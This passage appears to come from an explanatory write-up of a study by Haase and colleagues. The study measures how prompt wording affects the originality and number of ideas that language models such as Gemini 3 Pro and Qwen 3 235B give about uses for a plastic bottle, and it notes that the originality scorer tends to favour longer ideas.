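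The experiment therefore tests the effects of changes in wording and changes in meaning. Originality stayed about the same, on average, when only the wording changed, and rose when the prompt encouraged it. None of the prompts asked for more ideas, so it isn't surprising that they explained only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas. Even so, a minor rule against titles and colons reduced that number.

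Repeats explained a third of the variance in the number of ideas, so one reply is a poor guide to how many a model usually gives. The software that scored originality tended to rate longer ideas higher (a correlation of 0.35). When Haase and colleagues adjusted for length, Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place, but the thinking version of Qwen 3 235B rose from sixth to third. All the replies were about a plastic bottle, so the shares of variance could be quite different for a story or a letter.
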